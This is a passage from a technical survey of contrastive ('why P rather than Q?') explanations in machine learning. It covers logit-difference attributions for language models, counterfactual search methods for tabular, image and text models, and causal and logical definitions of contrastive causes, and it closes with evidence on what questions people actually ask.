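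Without a foil, one option is to explain the log-odds of the chosen token, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability. Its gradient equals the weighted contrast from the image methods. The log-probability has the same gradient multiplied by 1 − p, which is close to zero when the model is sure of its choice. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes this argument for methods that trace outputs to training data. The factor hardly matters for a single map, but tokens the model was sure of would barely count in a total over many tokens.

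Recent work on a model's internal parts also favours the logit difference. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares three output measures for training a method that finds the important parts, and the logit difference generally gave the best results. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that its method, which starts from a single logit, misses parts of the network that suppress an answer. Ferrando and colleagues did detect such parts in GPT-2 when they broke down the logit difference between two names.

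### Contrasting whole answers

People usually want to know why a chatbot gave one answer rather than another, and an answer can run to hundreds of tokens. The obvious way to compare whole answers is to add up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and subtract one total from the other. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses this difference for pairs of sentences like those in BLiMP, though its purpose is to find the training data responsible for a model's grammar.

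As long as the two answers are identical, their terms in the margin cancel. The first token where they differ adds an ordinary logit difference. After that, the remaining terms compare tokens that follow different texts, because each answer continues from its own beginning. For two answers that begin "Yes, because" and "No, because", the margin therefore mixes the reasons for "yes" rather than "no" with the reasons for everything the model wrote afterwards. A longer answer also tends to have a lower total because it has more terms.

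Other methods explain whole responses without a foil. *DeltaTrace* (2026) blanks out parts of the prompt and divides the resulting change in the response's log-probability among the blanked tokens. This explains why the response was likely, but not why it was more likely than another response.

When a model answers from a document, a natural foil for each token is the one the model would have produced at that point without the document. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a method that finds the answer tokens that depend on the document and contrasts each with this foil. A contrastive gradient norm, computed on probabilities, then shows which words of the document led the model to produce the actual token rather than the foil. Each contrast takes the preceding part of the answer as given.

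Taking the answer so far as given matters because a model's earlier tokens are also part of its input. When Nguyen let every token receive credit, the part of the answer already written got 29% of it and the question only 25%. Someone tracing a false statement in a summary could easily conclude from such a result that the source document played little role. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est". When the earlier French words can't receive credit, it goes to "black".

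The problem does not arise with reward models, because they rate each response from another model with a single score. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) changes the wording of two responses to explain why one scored higher than the other.

For ordinary language models, the most practical approach so far is to reduce the two answers to one pair of tokens. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, did this for failures of small Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. They looked for the first token where the answer went wrong and an alternative that would have led the model back toward a correct answer, then attributed the logit difference between the two. In one case, the model wrote a comma although the user had forbidden them. The attribution map for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, showed no sign that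 the word "commas" in the instruction counted against writing one, but the map for a 4-billion-parameter model did.

Tan and colleagues used a pair of tokens only if substituting the alternative led to a correct answer and the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher than the alternative's. They found a usable pair for 41% of the failures in mathematics, about 20% in coding and in following instructions, and only 17% on long tasks for AI agents. Some failures build up over several steps and have no single wrong token, so they suggest contrasting phrases or reasoning steps instead.

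## Searching for the smallest change that produces the foil

An attribution needs a single number to explain, and a long answer doesn't readily supply one. A counterfactual explanation only needs a way to tell whether the output has become the foil, so a search can keep changing the input until it has. For the patient with a fever and a cough, adding sputum gives pneumonia and removing the fever gives a cold. (A search for pertinent negatives is the special case that may only add things.)

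### The objective and the distance

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the search its standard form. Their example is a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. To find such a statement, they look for a new input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the new input x′, y′ is the score the user asks about, and d is the distance between x′ and the original input x. The first term pulls x′ towards the foil and the second keeps it near x. The search raises λ in steps until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

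The answer depends heavily on how d measures distance. The patient who has only a cough is diagnosed with a cold, and the foil here is pneumonia. Pneumonia ties with a cold when 2 × fever + 3 × sputum reaches 1.5. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest change is 0.5 of sputum and no fever, because sputum closes the gap faster. If d is the sum of the squared changes, small changes add very little to d, so the search spreads the change over both symptoms, with 0.23 of fever and 0.35 of sputum. The first answer is easier to understand, but neither describes a real patient, and rounding the second to whole symptoms returns the original patient.

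Which change counts as smallest also depends on the units of each feature. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for the smallest changes that would have given each student an average prediction. The table shows the results for three of their five students under two distance measures. The first is the sum of squared changes. The second is the sum of absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies in the data.

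| Original student | Sum of squares | Scaled absolute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 3.1, exam 39.0, white | Grades 1.5, exam 38.4 | Exam 34.0 |
| Grades 3.3, exam 28.0, black | Grades 5.3, exam 28.9, white | Exam 33.5, white |
| Grades 2.7, exam 18.3, white | Grades 8.4, exam 20.6 | Exam 34.9 |

With the unscaled distance, a one-point change in grade average counts the same as a one-point change in exam score, so the search returns an impossible average of 8.4. The grades stay unchanged when the distance is scaled. Wachter and colleagues also had to restrict race to 0 or 1, because the search had been returning values such as 0.3 and −1.0.

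Both black students in the sample got a counterfactual in which they were white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the network's prediction depended on race. A rule against changing race would make the advice more practical but hide the bias. The features a counterfactual may change should therefore depend on whether someone wants to act on a decision or contest it.

### Comparing two leaves of a tree

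Local foil trees apply the same idea to rules. Van der Waa and colleagues train a small decision tree, giving extra weight to inputs near the original one, then compare two of its leaves. The fact leaf is the one the original input reaches. The foil leaf is the leaf labelled with the foil that is the fewest tests away from the fact leaf. The explanation lists the tests on the path to the foil leaf that are not also on the path to the fact leaf.

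For the patient with a fever and a cough, a tree for pneumonia needs only one test, because the classifier returns pneumonia whenever there is sputum. A tree for a cold needs two, because the classifier returns a cold only if there is neither fever nor sputum. With extra weight on nearby inputs, the tree for a cold would test for fever first. The patient would land in the "fever" leaf after that one test, and the path to the foil leaf would be "no fever, no sputum". The explanation would then list both conditions, although the patient already has no sputum. A tree that tested for sputum first would have given only "no fever".

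On three small datasets and four kinds of model, the explanations averaged 1.33 tests. The trees matched the models' outputs fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. For three of the four models on the diabetes data, the average length was 0.98, so for some patients the tree produced no difference to report. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that the nearest foil leaf may cover few examples or misclassify many of them. They suggest searching for a more accurate leaf further away, although this makes the explanation longer.

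*ReasonX*, by State, Ruggieri and Turini, reasons exactly about the whole tree instead of comparing leaves. It turns each path into a set of linear inequalities, lets users add their own (that age can't decrease, for example), and uses a solver to find the closest input that satisfies them all. The input can also be incomplete. In one example, a tree labels a cup of water "liquid" if the room's temperature plus a heater's contribution is between 0 and 100 degrees. For a room at −10 degrees and a heater whose contribution is unknown, ReasonX answers that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Of the 17 tools State and colleagues compare, only theirs accepts incomplete inputs. But the reasoning is exact only for the tree, so if the tree stands in for a neural network, the explanation can be wrong wherever the two disagree.

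### Swapping and generating parts of images

Changing pixels freely is a poor way to explain an image classifier because the search tends to find patterns that mean nothing to people. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) avoid this by borrowing content from a "distractor", a real picture of the foil class.

Their bird-species network summarises each picture as a 7 × 7 grid of cells. Each edit replaces one cell of the original with one cell of the distractor. The search tries all 2,401 pairs of cells, runs the rest of the network on each result, and keeps the edit that raises the foil's log-probability the most. It repeats this with the remaining cells until the network predicts the foil. In one example, the explanation of why a bird is a crested auklet rather than a red-faced cormorant picks out the two birds' beaks.

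Goyal and colleagues needed an average of 7.4 edits to change the prediction when they chose the foil at random, and 5.3 when the foil was a similar species. For handwritten digits, the average was 2.67. Different distractor pictures led to the same most important cell in the original 78% of the time when the foil was the same, but only 42% of the time when the foils differed. The explanations therefore depend on the foil, whereas the contrastive Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat mostly did not.

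The swaps take place among the network's internal features, so they don't produce an image that could be fed to the network. The composite images in the paper only illustrate the edits, and some make no sense, such as one in which the distractor's long legs replace the original bird's head. The swapped cells showed the same body part in only 20% of cases. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, therefore allow swaps only between matching parts and draw on several distractors at once. They report explanations that are 27% more semantically consistent than a competing method's and an order of magnitude faster to compute.

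Goyal and colleagues also used their explanations to teach 26 graduate students to tell bird species apart. The students later identified 78.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.3% after seeing Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% with no explanations. The difference from Grad-CAM was significant only at a 51% confidence level, so it could easily be due to chance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, use a changed image only as an intermediate step. For "Why P rather than Q?", they minimise

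(logit of P)² − (logit of Q)² + γ × the mean squared change in all the other logits

while keeping the total change to the pixels below a fixed limit. The solver is projected gradient descent, a standard way of making adversarial attacks. They then compute Grad-CAM-style maps for Q on the original and the changed image and subtract one from the other. What the change strengthened forms a "negative" map of features that favour Q, and what it weakened forms a "positive" map.

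The last term keeps other classes from interfering with the contrast. The squares are odd, though, because if Q's logit starts out negative, minimising the formula as printed pushes it further down. The formula also doesn't require Q to become the predicted class.

The published scores are weak evidence of how well the method answers contrastive questions. In a test that removes and restores the most important pixels, the method scored 40.06 on one network, against 39.95 for the best rival, but that test measured answers to "Why P?". A hundred students gave its maps an average confidence rating of 4.34 out of 5, compared with 4.02 for Grad-CAM. They rated how convincing the maps were, so a misleading map could also have scored well.

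Newer methods generate the missing content. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps, and a signal from the classifier can steer those steps towards the foil. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) argue that earlier methods of generating such images scatter changes over the whole picture, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Their method changes only a chosen region, which users can draw themselves. A generator built on a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of diffusion models, fills in that region while the classifier steers it. If the region contains only a bird's beak and the output changes, then changing the beak was enough to make the difference. This doesn't show whether the beak's colour, shape or texture mattered, because a generator that paints a realistic cormorant's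 beak will change all three together.

### Editing a text

There is no measure of distance between texts as natural as counting changed symptoms, and most random edits make a text ungrammatical. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) train a second language model to make the edits.

The first stage blanks out the words with the largest gradients for a text's label and trains the editor to restore them, given the label and the remaining words. This teaches the editor which wording goes with which label. The second stage blanks out part of the text to be explained and gives the editor the foil as the label. The editor proposes 15 replacements, and the classifier scores each one. A binary search looks for the smallest share of words, up to 55%, whose replacement produces the foil. If no proposal produces it, the best three go into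 another round, for up to three rounds.

One reading-comprehension question asks how Ann and her children are travelling to Linda's home. The model answers "by train" because the letter in the passage includes a promise to meet Ann "at the train station". When the foil is "on foot", MiCE replaces that phrase with "at your home on foot".

| Task | Edits that produced the foil | Average share of words changed |
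|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17% |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99% | 26% |
| Reading comprehension | 92% | 33% |

The edited texts were about as fluent as the originals, as measured with another language model. The first stage mainly helps keep the edits short. Without it, the film reviews still changed class 99.5% of the time, but the edits changed 36% of the words.

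The most useful finding came from very short edits, which suggested that the classifier had learned to look for a review's score and sometimes ignore the rest. MiCE flipped the classifier's prediction for one glowing review from positive to negative just by changing its rating from 7/10 to 4/10. Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review and found that numerical ratings were among the words MiCE replaced disproportionately often. No reader would say a review is positive because of its score, so the explanation is faithful to the classifier but implausible to a reader.

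MiCE's edits differ from those people make. On 76 reviews that people had rewritten to reverse their meaning, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words the people had changed, although its edits were nearly as short. The two sets of edits had no reason to match, because the people were changing the review's meaning and MiCE was changing the classifier's output.

### Editing a prompt or a response

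A chatbot has no list of classes, so a search needs another way to recognise the foil. In *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) let the user supply a scoring function that compares the new response with the original. One of their functions measures whether the new response contradicts the original, and another measures whether it is less helpful. The search then looks for the fewest edits to the prompt that produce a response scoring above a threshold.

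The simple version splits the prompt into words or short phrases. It blanks out each in turn, has a small model fill the gap, sends every edited prompt to the chatbot and scores the responses. If none passes the threshold, it keeps the best edit and tries the remaining words or phrases. On a long document, this takes too many calls to the chatbot. CELL, the main version, has a fixed limit on calls and divides them between new edits and further changes to the most promising ones.

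On 500 short prompts about moral questions, CELL found a less helpful response from Llama 3.1 in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on model and phrase size, and a contradictory one in 58% to 79%. In one example, Llama called political trends complex when asked about "right-wing conservatism" but gave the opposite answer when the prompt omitted "right-wing".

Luss and colleagues also tried asking a Llama model to edit the prompt so that the response would contradict the original. This worked 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL. The comparison is uneven because CELL tests edits until one works, while the Llama model had a single attempt.

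The user can ask for a contradictory response but not a particular one, so such an edit can at most explain why the chatbot gave this response rather than one that contradicts it. A chatbot's wording is also usually partly random. CELL's score compares the new response with only one original response, so it doesn't show whether the edit caused the contradiction or the original prompt would sometimes have produced it anyway.

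Reward models are easier to test because their scores don't vary from run to run. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang and colleagues have GPT-4o edit a pair of responses, making the preferred one worse or the rejected one better along each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and length. An edit that reverses the reward model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual.

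They found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of comparisons about harmlessness and 80% about helpfulness, but only 33% in a dataset with much longer responses. Random edits by GPT-4o succeeded in 22%, 21% and 4%, respectively. Counting how often each attribute reverses a preference gives a rough profile of a reward model. Of the three models they tested, the one trained on harmlessness data was the most sensitive to added harm, as one would hope.

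The edits also revealed strange preferences. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, that same model rightly preferred a response that avoided answering. Yet it scored this response even higher after GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added false information. Two larger reward models also favoured disrespectful edits. The result of a single edit needs cautious interpretation, because a rewrite that makes a response less polite may also change its length or tone.

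### Does the change explain the contrast?

There is a good argument that the smallest change that produces the foil explains why the model gave P rather than Q. Lipton's difference condition works best when there is a second case to compare, and the search constructs one by running a changed input through the same model. Keeping the change small gives the two cases the "largely similar history" that Lipton asked for. Ross and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", whose answer is the drawer. Deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", while changing "clean" to "dirty" makes it "in the laundry hamper". In both cases, the edit affects the word that a person would mention when explaining the difference.

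The argument fails when the foil must also outscore a third class. For the patient with a cough and sputum but no fever, the answer to "Why pneumonia rather than flu?" is the sputum. But removing the sputum changes the prediction to a cold, so the smallest change that yields flu is to remove the sputum and add a fever. The counterfactual explanation therefore includes the fever, which is needed only for flu to outscore a cold and has no bearing on pneumonia versus flu.

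If the search only has to rank flu above pneumonia, it changes the sputum alone. That change answers the contrastive question, but the model's new output isn't flu, the foil. This conflict can't arise when only two outputs are possible, as with a loan decision or a reward model's choice between two responses.

Even when only two outputs are possible, a single counterfactual can give only a partial answer. Wachter and colleagues describe an old expert system that recommends a tax cut if inflation is high and there is a trade deficit. Either lower inflation or no deficit would have reversed the recommendation, but someone told only about inflation will think it was the whole reason. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, which makes the explanation more complete but longer. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a similar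 trade-off in general terms. Explanations that give necessary reasons are concise but may not exist, while those that give sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous.

A feature's absence from a counterfactual also doesn't show that the model ignored it. The law school network depended on race, but race never appeared in the counterfactuals for white students. Conversely, if a search doesn't find the smallest change, the counterfactual can include changes that weren't needed. Ross and colleagues concede that part of a MiCE edit might have been enough, so a reader can't assume that every changed word mattered.

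### Changes that nobody can see

For an image classifier, the smallest change that yields the foil is often an adversarial one, which shifts many pixels by amounts too small to see. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". The change meets their definition, but a person who sees two photographs that look identical but have different labels learns very little about why the first got its label.

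They attribute the problem partly to distance measures that favour tiny changes to many pixels, and partly to changed images that fall slightly outside the range of real ones. They conclude that a counterfactual has to come from a "possible world" as well as a close one. In 2017 they thought researchers needed a better description of real images before anyone could rely on image counterfactuals. Distractors and image generators are attempts to provide that description.

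A method that allows only realistic changes, however, can miss part of how the classifier behaves. The classifier really does respond to the pixels altered in the invisible change, but such a method may explain the output by the shape of a beak and never show that faint noise would have had the same effect. A bird-watcher may prefer the explanation about the beak, but a developer checking whether the classifier is safe to use needs to know about the noise.

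### The assumptions behind the advice

Counterfactual explanations are popular with companies and lawyers partly because they seem to tell people what to do next. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that they are useful only if several things hold that people easily overlook:

- The change in a feature corresponds to something a person can actually do.
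- The training data alone can show how to compare a change in one feature with a change in another.
- The features matter only to this decision and not to the rest of the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, is monotonic and has only two outcomes.

The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend relies on the second assumption, because it treats a typical variation in exam scores as equal to a typical variation in grades, regardless of how hard each is for a particular student to achieve. "Monotonic" means that increasing a helpful input never makes the outcome worse. Without this property, an applicant who is told that £45,000 would have been enough could reapply with £50,000 and be refused again. The example of the patient with a cough and sputum shows what can go wrong when there are more than two outcomes.

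Some of these problems have partial remedies. Wachter and colleagues described their distance measure as a first choice to be refined for each person and task, and they accepted that some features can't change. They left out a causal model of how changing one feature affects others, arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. ReasonX lets users specify which changes are possible, if they can write them as linear constraints. None of these remedies helps if the bank replaces its model before the applicant returns.

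Barocas and colleagues also point out that counterfactual explanations give power to the company that made the decision. Usually several changes would have reversed the decision, and the company chooses which ones to mention. Offering more counterfactuals would limit that discretion, but each one reveals another point at which the decision flips, and companies often want to keep their models secret.

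## Definitions in causal models and logic

A heuristic search can stop too early, make unnecessary changes, or bring in a class other than P or Q. Calling any of these a mistake requires a definition of a correct answer that doesn't depend on the search method. Some researchers have written such definitions for models described as systems of causes and effects, and others for models described as logical formulas.

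### Causes in a structural model

A structural causal model is a set of variables. A few take their values from outside the model, and each of the others has a rule that computes its value from other variables. To find out what would have happened in a different case, one overrides a variable with a new value and recomputes everything that depends on it. The symptom classifier fits this format because the patient determines the three symptoms and the symptoms determine the diagnosis.

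The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used these models to define an actual cause. In Halpern's simplified version of 2015, a set of values caused an event if it meets three conditions:

- The values and the event both occurred.
- Different values for the same variables would have prevented the event, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

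For the patient with a fever and a cough, the diagnosis of flu has two causes, the fever and the absence of sputum. The cough isn't a cause, because without it the diagnosis would still have been flu.

Miller extends this definition with the difference condition. A contrastive cause of "P rather than Q" is a pair of different values for the same variables. The actual values must be at least part of a cause of P, and the other values must be at least part of a cause of Q in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The pair must cover as many variables as these conditions permit.

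Miller gives the example of a program that identifies arthropods by looking up an animal's features in a table. It answers "unknown" if they match no entry. A bee has six legs, five compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. All of these are causes of the output "bee", since changing any one of them would change the output. But there are only two contrastive causes when the question is "Why a bee rather than a fly?": a stinger rather than none, and four wings rather than two. The legs and eyes are excluded because a fly has the same number of each.

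In Miller's terms, an explanation must also tell people something they didn't know. Suppose a program labels a spider "unknown" because it has lost a leg, and the person asking knows about its eyes but not its legs. The answer to "Why unknown?" is that it has seven legs. The answer to "Why unknown rather than spider?" also tells the person that the program requires a spider to have eight.

Miller defines bi-factual causes separately, requiring each half of the pair to be part of a cause in its own case, so the definition needs no hypothetical situation. If we compare the flu patient with the one who has a cough and sputum, the only contrastive cause is the sputum, because the second patient's lack of fever didn't cause the pneumonia diagnosis.

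The two cases can also come from different models, and the pair may then include rules that changed between the models. This covers questions about why an updated model gives a new answer. It would help little with a retrained neural network, because retraining usually changes almost every weight.

Under Miller's definition, the answer to "Why pneumonia rather than flu?" for the patient with a cough and sputum is the sputum alone. This leaves out the irrelevant fever that the search for the smallest change included.

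However, this answer conflicts with one of Miller's theorems, which states that switching all the contrastive causes to their foil values makes the foil true. Removing this patient's sputum gives a cold, not flu. The proof counts any further change that the foil requires as another contrastive cause, without showing that the variable's actual value helped cause the fact. Miller concedes that it is hard to argue that any such definition is correct, and offers the theorems as evidence that this one behaves sensibly. Here the problem seems to lie more with the theorem than with the definition.

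Applying the definition requires a causal graph. For a classifier, the graph can run from the input features to the output. Miller points out that such a graph represents what caused the label, not what made the animal a spider. If the graph leaves out the scores, the definition applies only to the output. For the patient with only a cough, the answer to "Why a cold rather than pneumonia?" is then just the lack of sputum, and it omits the lack of fever, which also keeps pneumonia's score below a cold's.

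### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use logic instead of causal graphs. They need a logical encoding of the model, meaning formulas that specify which inputs lead to which output, and they define two kinds of explanation:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the input's features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take.
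- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only those features can alter the output.

"Minimal" here means that no feature can be dropped from the set. Another set may still have fewer features.

The symptom classifier returns pneumonia whenever there is sputum, flu if there is a fever without sputum, and a cold if there is neither. A check of all eight possible patients shows that those with the same diagnosis get the same explanations.

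| Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | {fever, no sputum} | {fever} and {no sputum} |
| Pneumonia | {sputum} | {sputum} |
| Cold | {no fever, no sputum} | {no fever} and {no sputum} |

The abductive explanation for flu is stricter than the pertinent positive, which was the fever alone, because it also includes the absence of sputum.

Ignatiev and colleagues' main result is that each family of explanations determines the other. A hitting set of a family shares at least one member with every set in that family. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. In the row for flu, the contrastive explanations are {fever} and {no sputum}. A set must contain both features to hit both explanations, so the abductive explanation is {fever, no sputum}. In the other direction, either feature alone is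 enough to hit {fever, no sputum}, so the contrastive explanations are {fever} and {no sputum}.

Fixing some features guarantees the output only if no change to the others can alter it. So the unfixed features can't include all the features of any contrastive explanation, which means the fixed ones must include at least one feature from each contrastive explanation.

A feature that can change the output by itself therefore belongs to every abductive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues looked for such features in a model that distinguishes real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Many were pixels at the edges of the image. The generator often left a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had apparently learned to detect them.

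The name "contrastive" is misleading because the definition has no foil. Removing the fever gives a cold and adding sputum gives pneumonia, but the table lists both changes as explanations of why the output is flu rather than anything else. Ignatiev and colleagues call these basic contrastive explanations and also describe a targeted kind. To find a targeted explanation, a program lets all the features vary and requires the output to be the foil. Then, one at a time, it restores each feature to its actual value if the foil remains possible. For the flu patient, this gives {no sputum} when the foil is pneumonia and {fever} when it is a cold.

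The hitting-set result doesn't hold for targeted explanations. For the patient with a cough and sputum, the only targeted explanation for flu is {sputum, no fever}. One of its minimal hitting sets is {no fever}, which doesn't guarantee pneumonia. The targeted version also reintroduces the irrelevant fever, because it again requires flu to outscore a cold.

### Giving a reason for each side

A targeted explanation lists what would have to change, but doesn't explain why the result would then be Q. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues look for a reason for P and a reason for Q that have as much in common as possible. Their answer has a shared part, a part for the fact (P) and a part for the foil (Q). The shared part must guarantee P and not Q when combined with the fact's part, and Q and not P when combined with the foil's part. The shared part and the fact's part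 must also be true of the case. The best answer has the shortest total length, and ties are broken by the longest shared part.

The table shows the answers for the symptom classifier. The first two questions are about the patient with a fever and a cough, and the third is about the patient with a cough and sputum.

| Question | Shared | For the fact | For the foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why flu rather than pneumonia? | fever | no sputum | sputum |
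| Why flu rather than a cold? | no sputum | fever | no fever |
| Why pneumonia rather than flu? | (nothing) | sputum | fever and no sputum |

The third answer solves the problem of the irrelevant fever differently than Miller's definition does. It gives sputum as the whole reason for pneumonia and mentions fever only as something flu requires.

This is one of five related definitions. Another requires the shared part and the fact's part to describe the case completely, so the answer is the smallest change that produces the foil. A third compares two actual cases, as in a bi-factual question. The remaining two compare whole classes, one by describing both in full and the other by finding the shortest formula that is true of every P and no Q. If P is flu and Q is pneumonia, that formula is "no sputum".

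Short reasons and small changes can conflict. Geibinger and colleagues imagine a classifier that calls any bird with a beak pouch a pelican. It calls a bird without a pouch a seagull if the bird is small and has either a grey wing or a white body with webbed feet. A large white bird with webbed feet and a pouch is therefore a pelican. The smallest change that makes it a seagull is to remove the pouch and make the bird small. But the definition based on short reasons also adds a grey wing, because "grey wing" is shorter than "white body and webbed feet". Someone who followed this answer as advice would make an unnecessary change.

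Finding the shortest answer is computationally hard. Geibinger and colleagues prove that three of their five problems, and simplified versions of the other two, are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which places them one level above NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem, but for these problems even checking is hard because it requires showing that a formula guarantees P for every possible input.

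They implemented three of the definitions in answer set programming, in which the programmer writes down rules that a solution must satisfy and a solver searches for one. The program guesses the three formulas, checks what they guarantee and prefers shorter ones. They tried it on decision trees with a depth of three or four, which described each input by four to seven yes-or-no properties. In one case, a flower was an iris versicolor rather than a virginica because its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide. (The paper's text says that longer petals would have made it a virginica, but according to the paper's own formulas, it would still have been a versicolor.)

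### Contrasts in a knowledge base

Some AI systems draw conclusions from a knowledge base of explicit statements instead of using a trained model. Description logics are a family of languages for writing these knowledge bases, including large medical ones like SNOMED CT. *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines contrastive explanations for description logics.

In one example, a company hires qualified AI experts, and anyone who publishes on an AI topic counts as an AI expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on pure mathematics. The contrast can be between individuals ("Why did the company hire Alice rather than Bob?") or between concepts ("Why is Bob a theorist rather than an AI expert?").

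For the first question, the method finds a minimal set of statements that implies Alice gets the job. It then finds a minimal set of missing statements that would lead to the same conclusion about Bob. It removes everything the two derivations share, including statements that match once Bob's name replaces Alice's, such as those about being qualified. The remaining difference is that Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob doesn't.

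Mahmood and colleagues found that a direct translation of Lipton's condition, which lists the reasons for the fact and the statements missing for the foil, can omit information needed to make sense of the explanation. For example, Bob would also get the job if mathematics counted as an AI topic, but this makes sense only to someone who knows that Bob publishes on mathematics. The translation omits that fact because it is already in the knowledge base and so isn't missing. Their definition therefore also lists the true statements that matter only to the foil. It adds any statements that the missing ones would contradict, such as a rule that no theorist can be an AI expert, if the knowledge base contained one.

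Contrasts between individuals are much easier to compute than contrasts between concepts. In the simple description logic EL, a program can reuse Alice's derivation with Bob's name in it, which takes polynomial time. For concepts, deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete in EL and ExpTime-complete in the richer logic ALC. Mahmood and colleagues tested only contrasts between individuals. On 41 real knowledge bases with at most 10,000 statements each, computing an explanation took 0.4 seconds on average, and the explanation typically involved one missing statement.

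### The size of model that exact methods can handle

The amount of computation an exact explanation needs depends partly on what "minimal" means. A program can find a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped by testing the features one by one, with one solver call for each. Finding the sufficient set with the fewest features is much harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that this is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for a restricted kind of neural network that adds up the effects of small groups of features.

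The type of model also matters. For a single decision tree with yes-or-no features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a way to compute every basic contrastive explanation in polynomial time. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues computed every abductive and contrastive explanation for models made of 50 small trees per class, which took an average of 0.1 to 17 seconds per input, depending on the dataset. For the slowest dataset, which covered German credit decisions, the average decision had 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations, so someone still has to choose which to show an applicant.

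By 2026, researchers could also get a stronger guarantee from small neural networks. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) divides the features into those to change, those that must stay the same and those that can take any value. To change the flu patient's diagnosis to a cold, for instance, one would remove the fever and keep the sputum absent, while the cough could be present or absent. An ordinary counterfactual gives only one changed patient, so it doesn't show that the cough is irrelevant.

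The three researchers explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. Their method took an average of 2.1 seconds for tree models and 0.3 seconds for neural networks with 273 to 1,121 parameters, and it finished every time. The explanations changed about two features on average. For the networks, about 21 other features had to stay the same, and in 22% of cases no feature was free to vary, so the guarantee covered only a single input. Choosing better values for the changed features reduced that share to 12%. The definition allows a named foil, but these tests accepted any change of output.

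Larger networks require compromises. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use approximate bounds to discard irrelevant features in medium-sized and large networks. The remaining features may not be a minimal set, so they also estimate how far from minimal it could be. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) handles image networks with tens of millions of parameters, but it takes about an hour per image and requires networks specially trained to be easier to verify. It covers only feedforward networks with simple piecewise-linear units, whereas even the smallest Qwen3 model in the study of language model failures is a transformer with 600 million parameters.

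## Whether contrastive explanations fit what people ask and help them

A logical definition can establish whether an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" is correct for a given model, but not whether people want or can use that answer. The case for contrastive explanations also depends on three claims: people explain things by contrast, contrastive outputs resemble the reasons people give, and these outputs help people. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

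### What people ask

According to *Explainable AI* (2017), most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists who study explanation think that every why-question has a foil, stated or not. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports 168 questions that people asked about a planning program's output, and classes 151 (89.9%) as contrastive why-questions about a decision in the plan. But the most common kind only asked why the plan included some action, without naming an alternative, so it counts as contrastive only if one already accepts that it has an implied foil. The figure therefore shows that people mostly ask why, but not that they had a foil in mind.

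The questions from people who did name a foil are better evidence. When the plan lacked an action they had expected, these people tended to ask why it contained another action instead. This fits Van Bouwel and Weber's view that contrastive questions come from surprise.

People also want to know many things that no contrastive explanation covers. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), the second-largest category of questions is about what the robot can do. Other questions are about how long a task will take, whether it went well, or whether any food in the house has expired.

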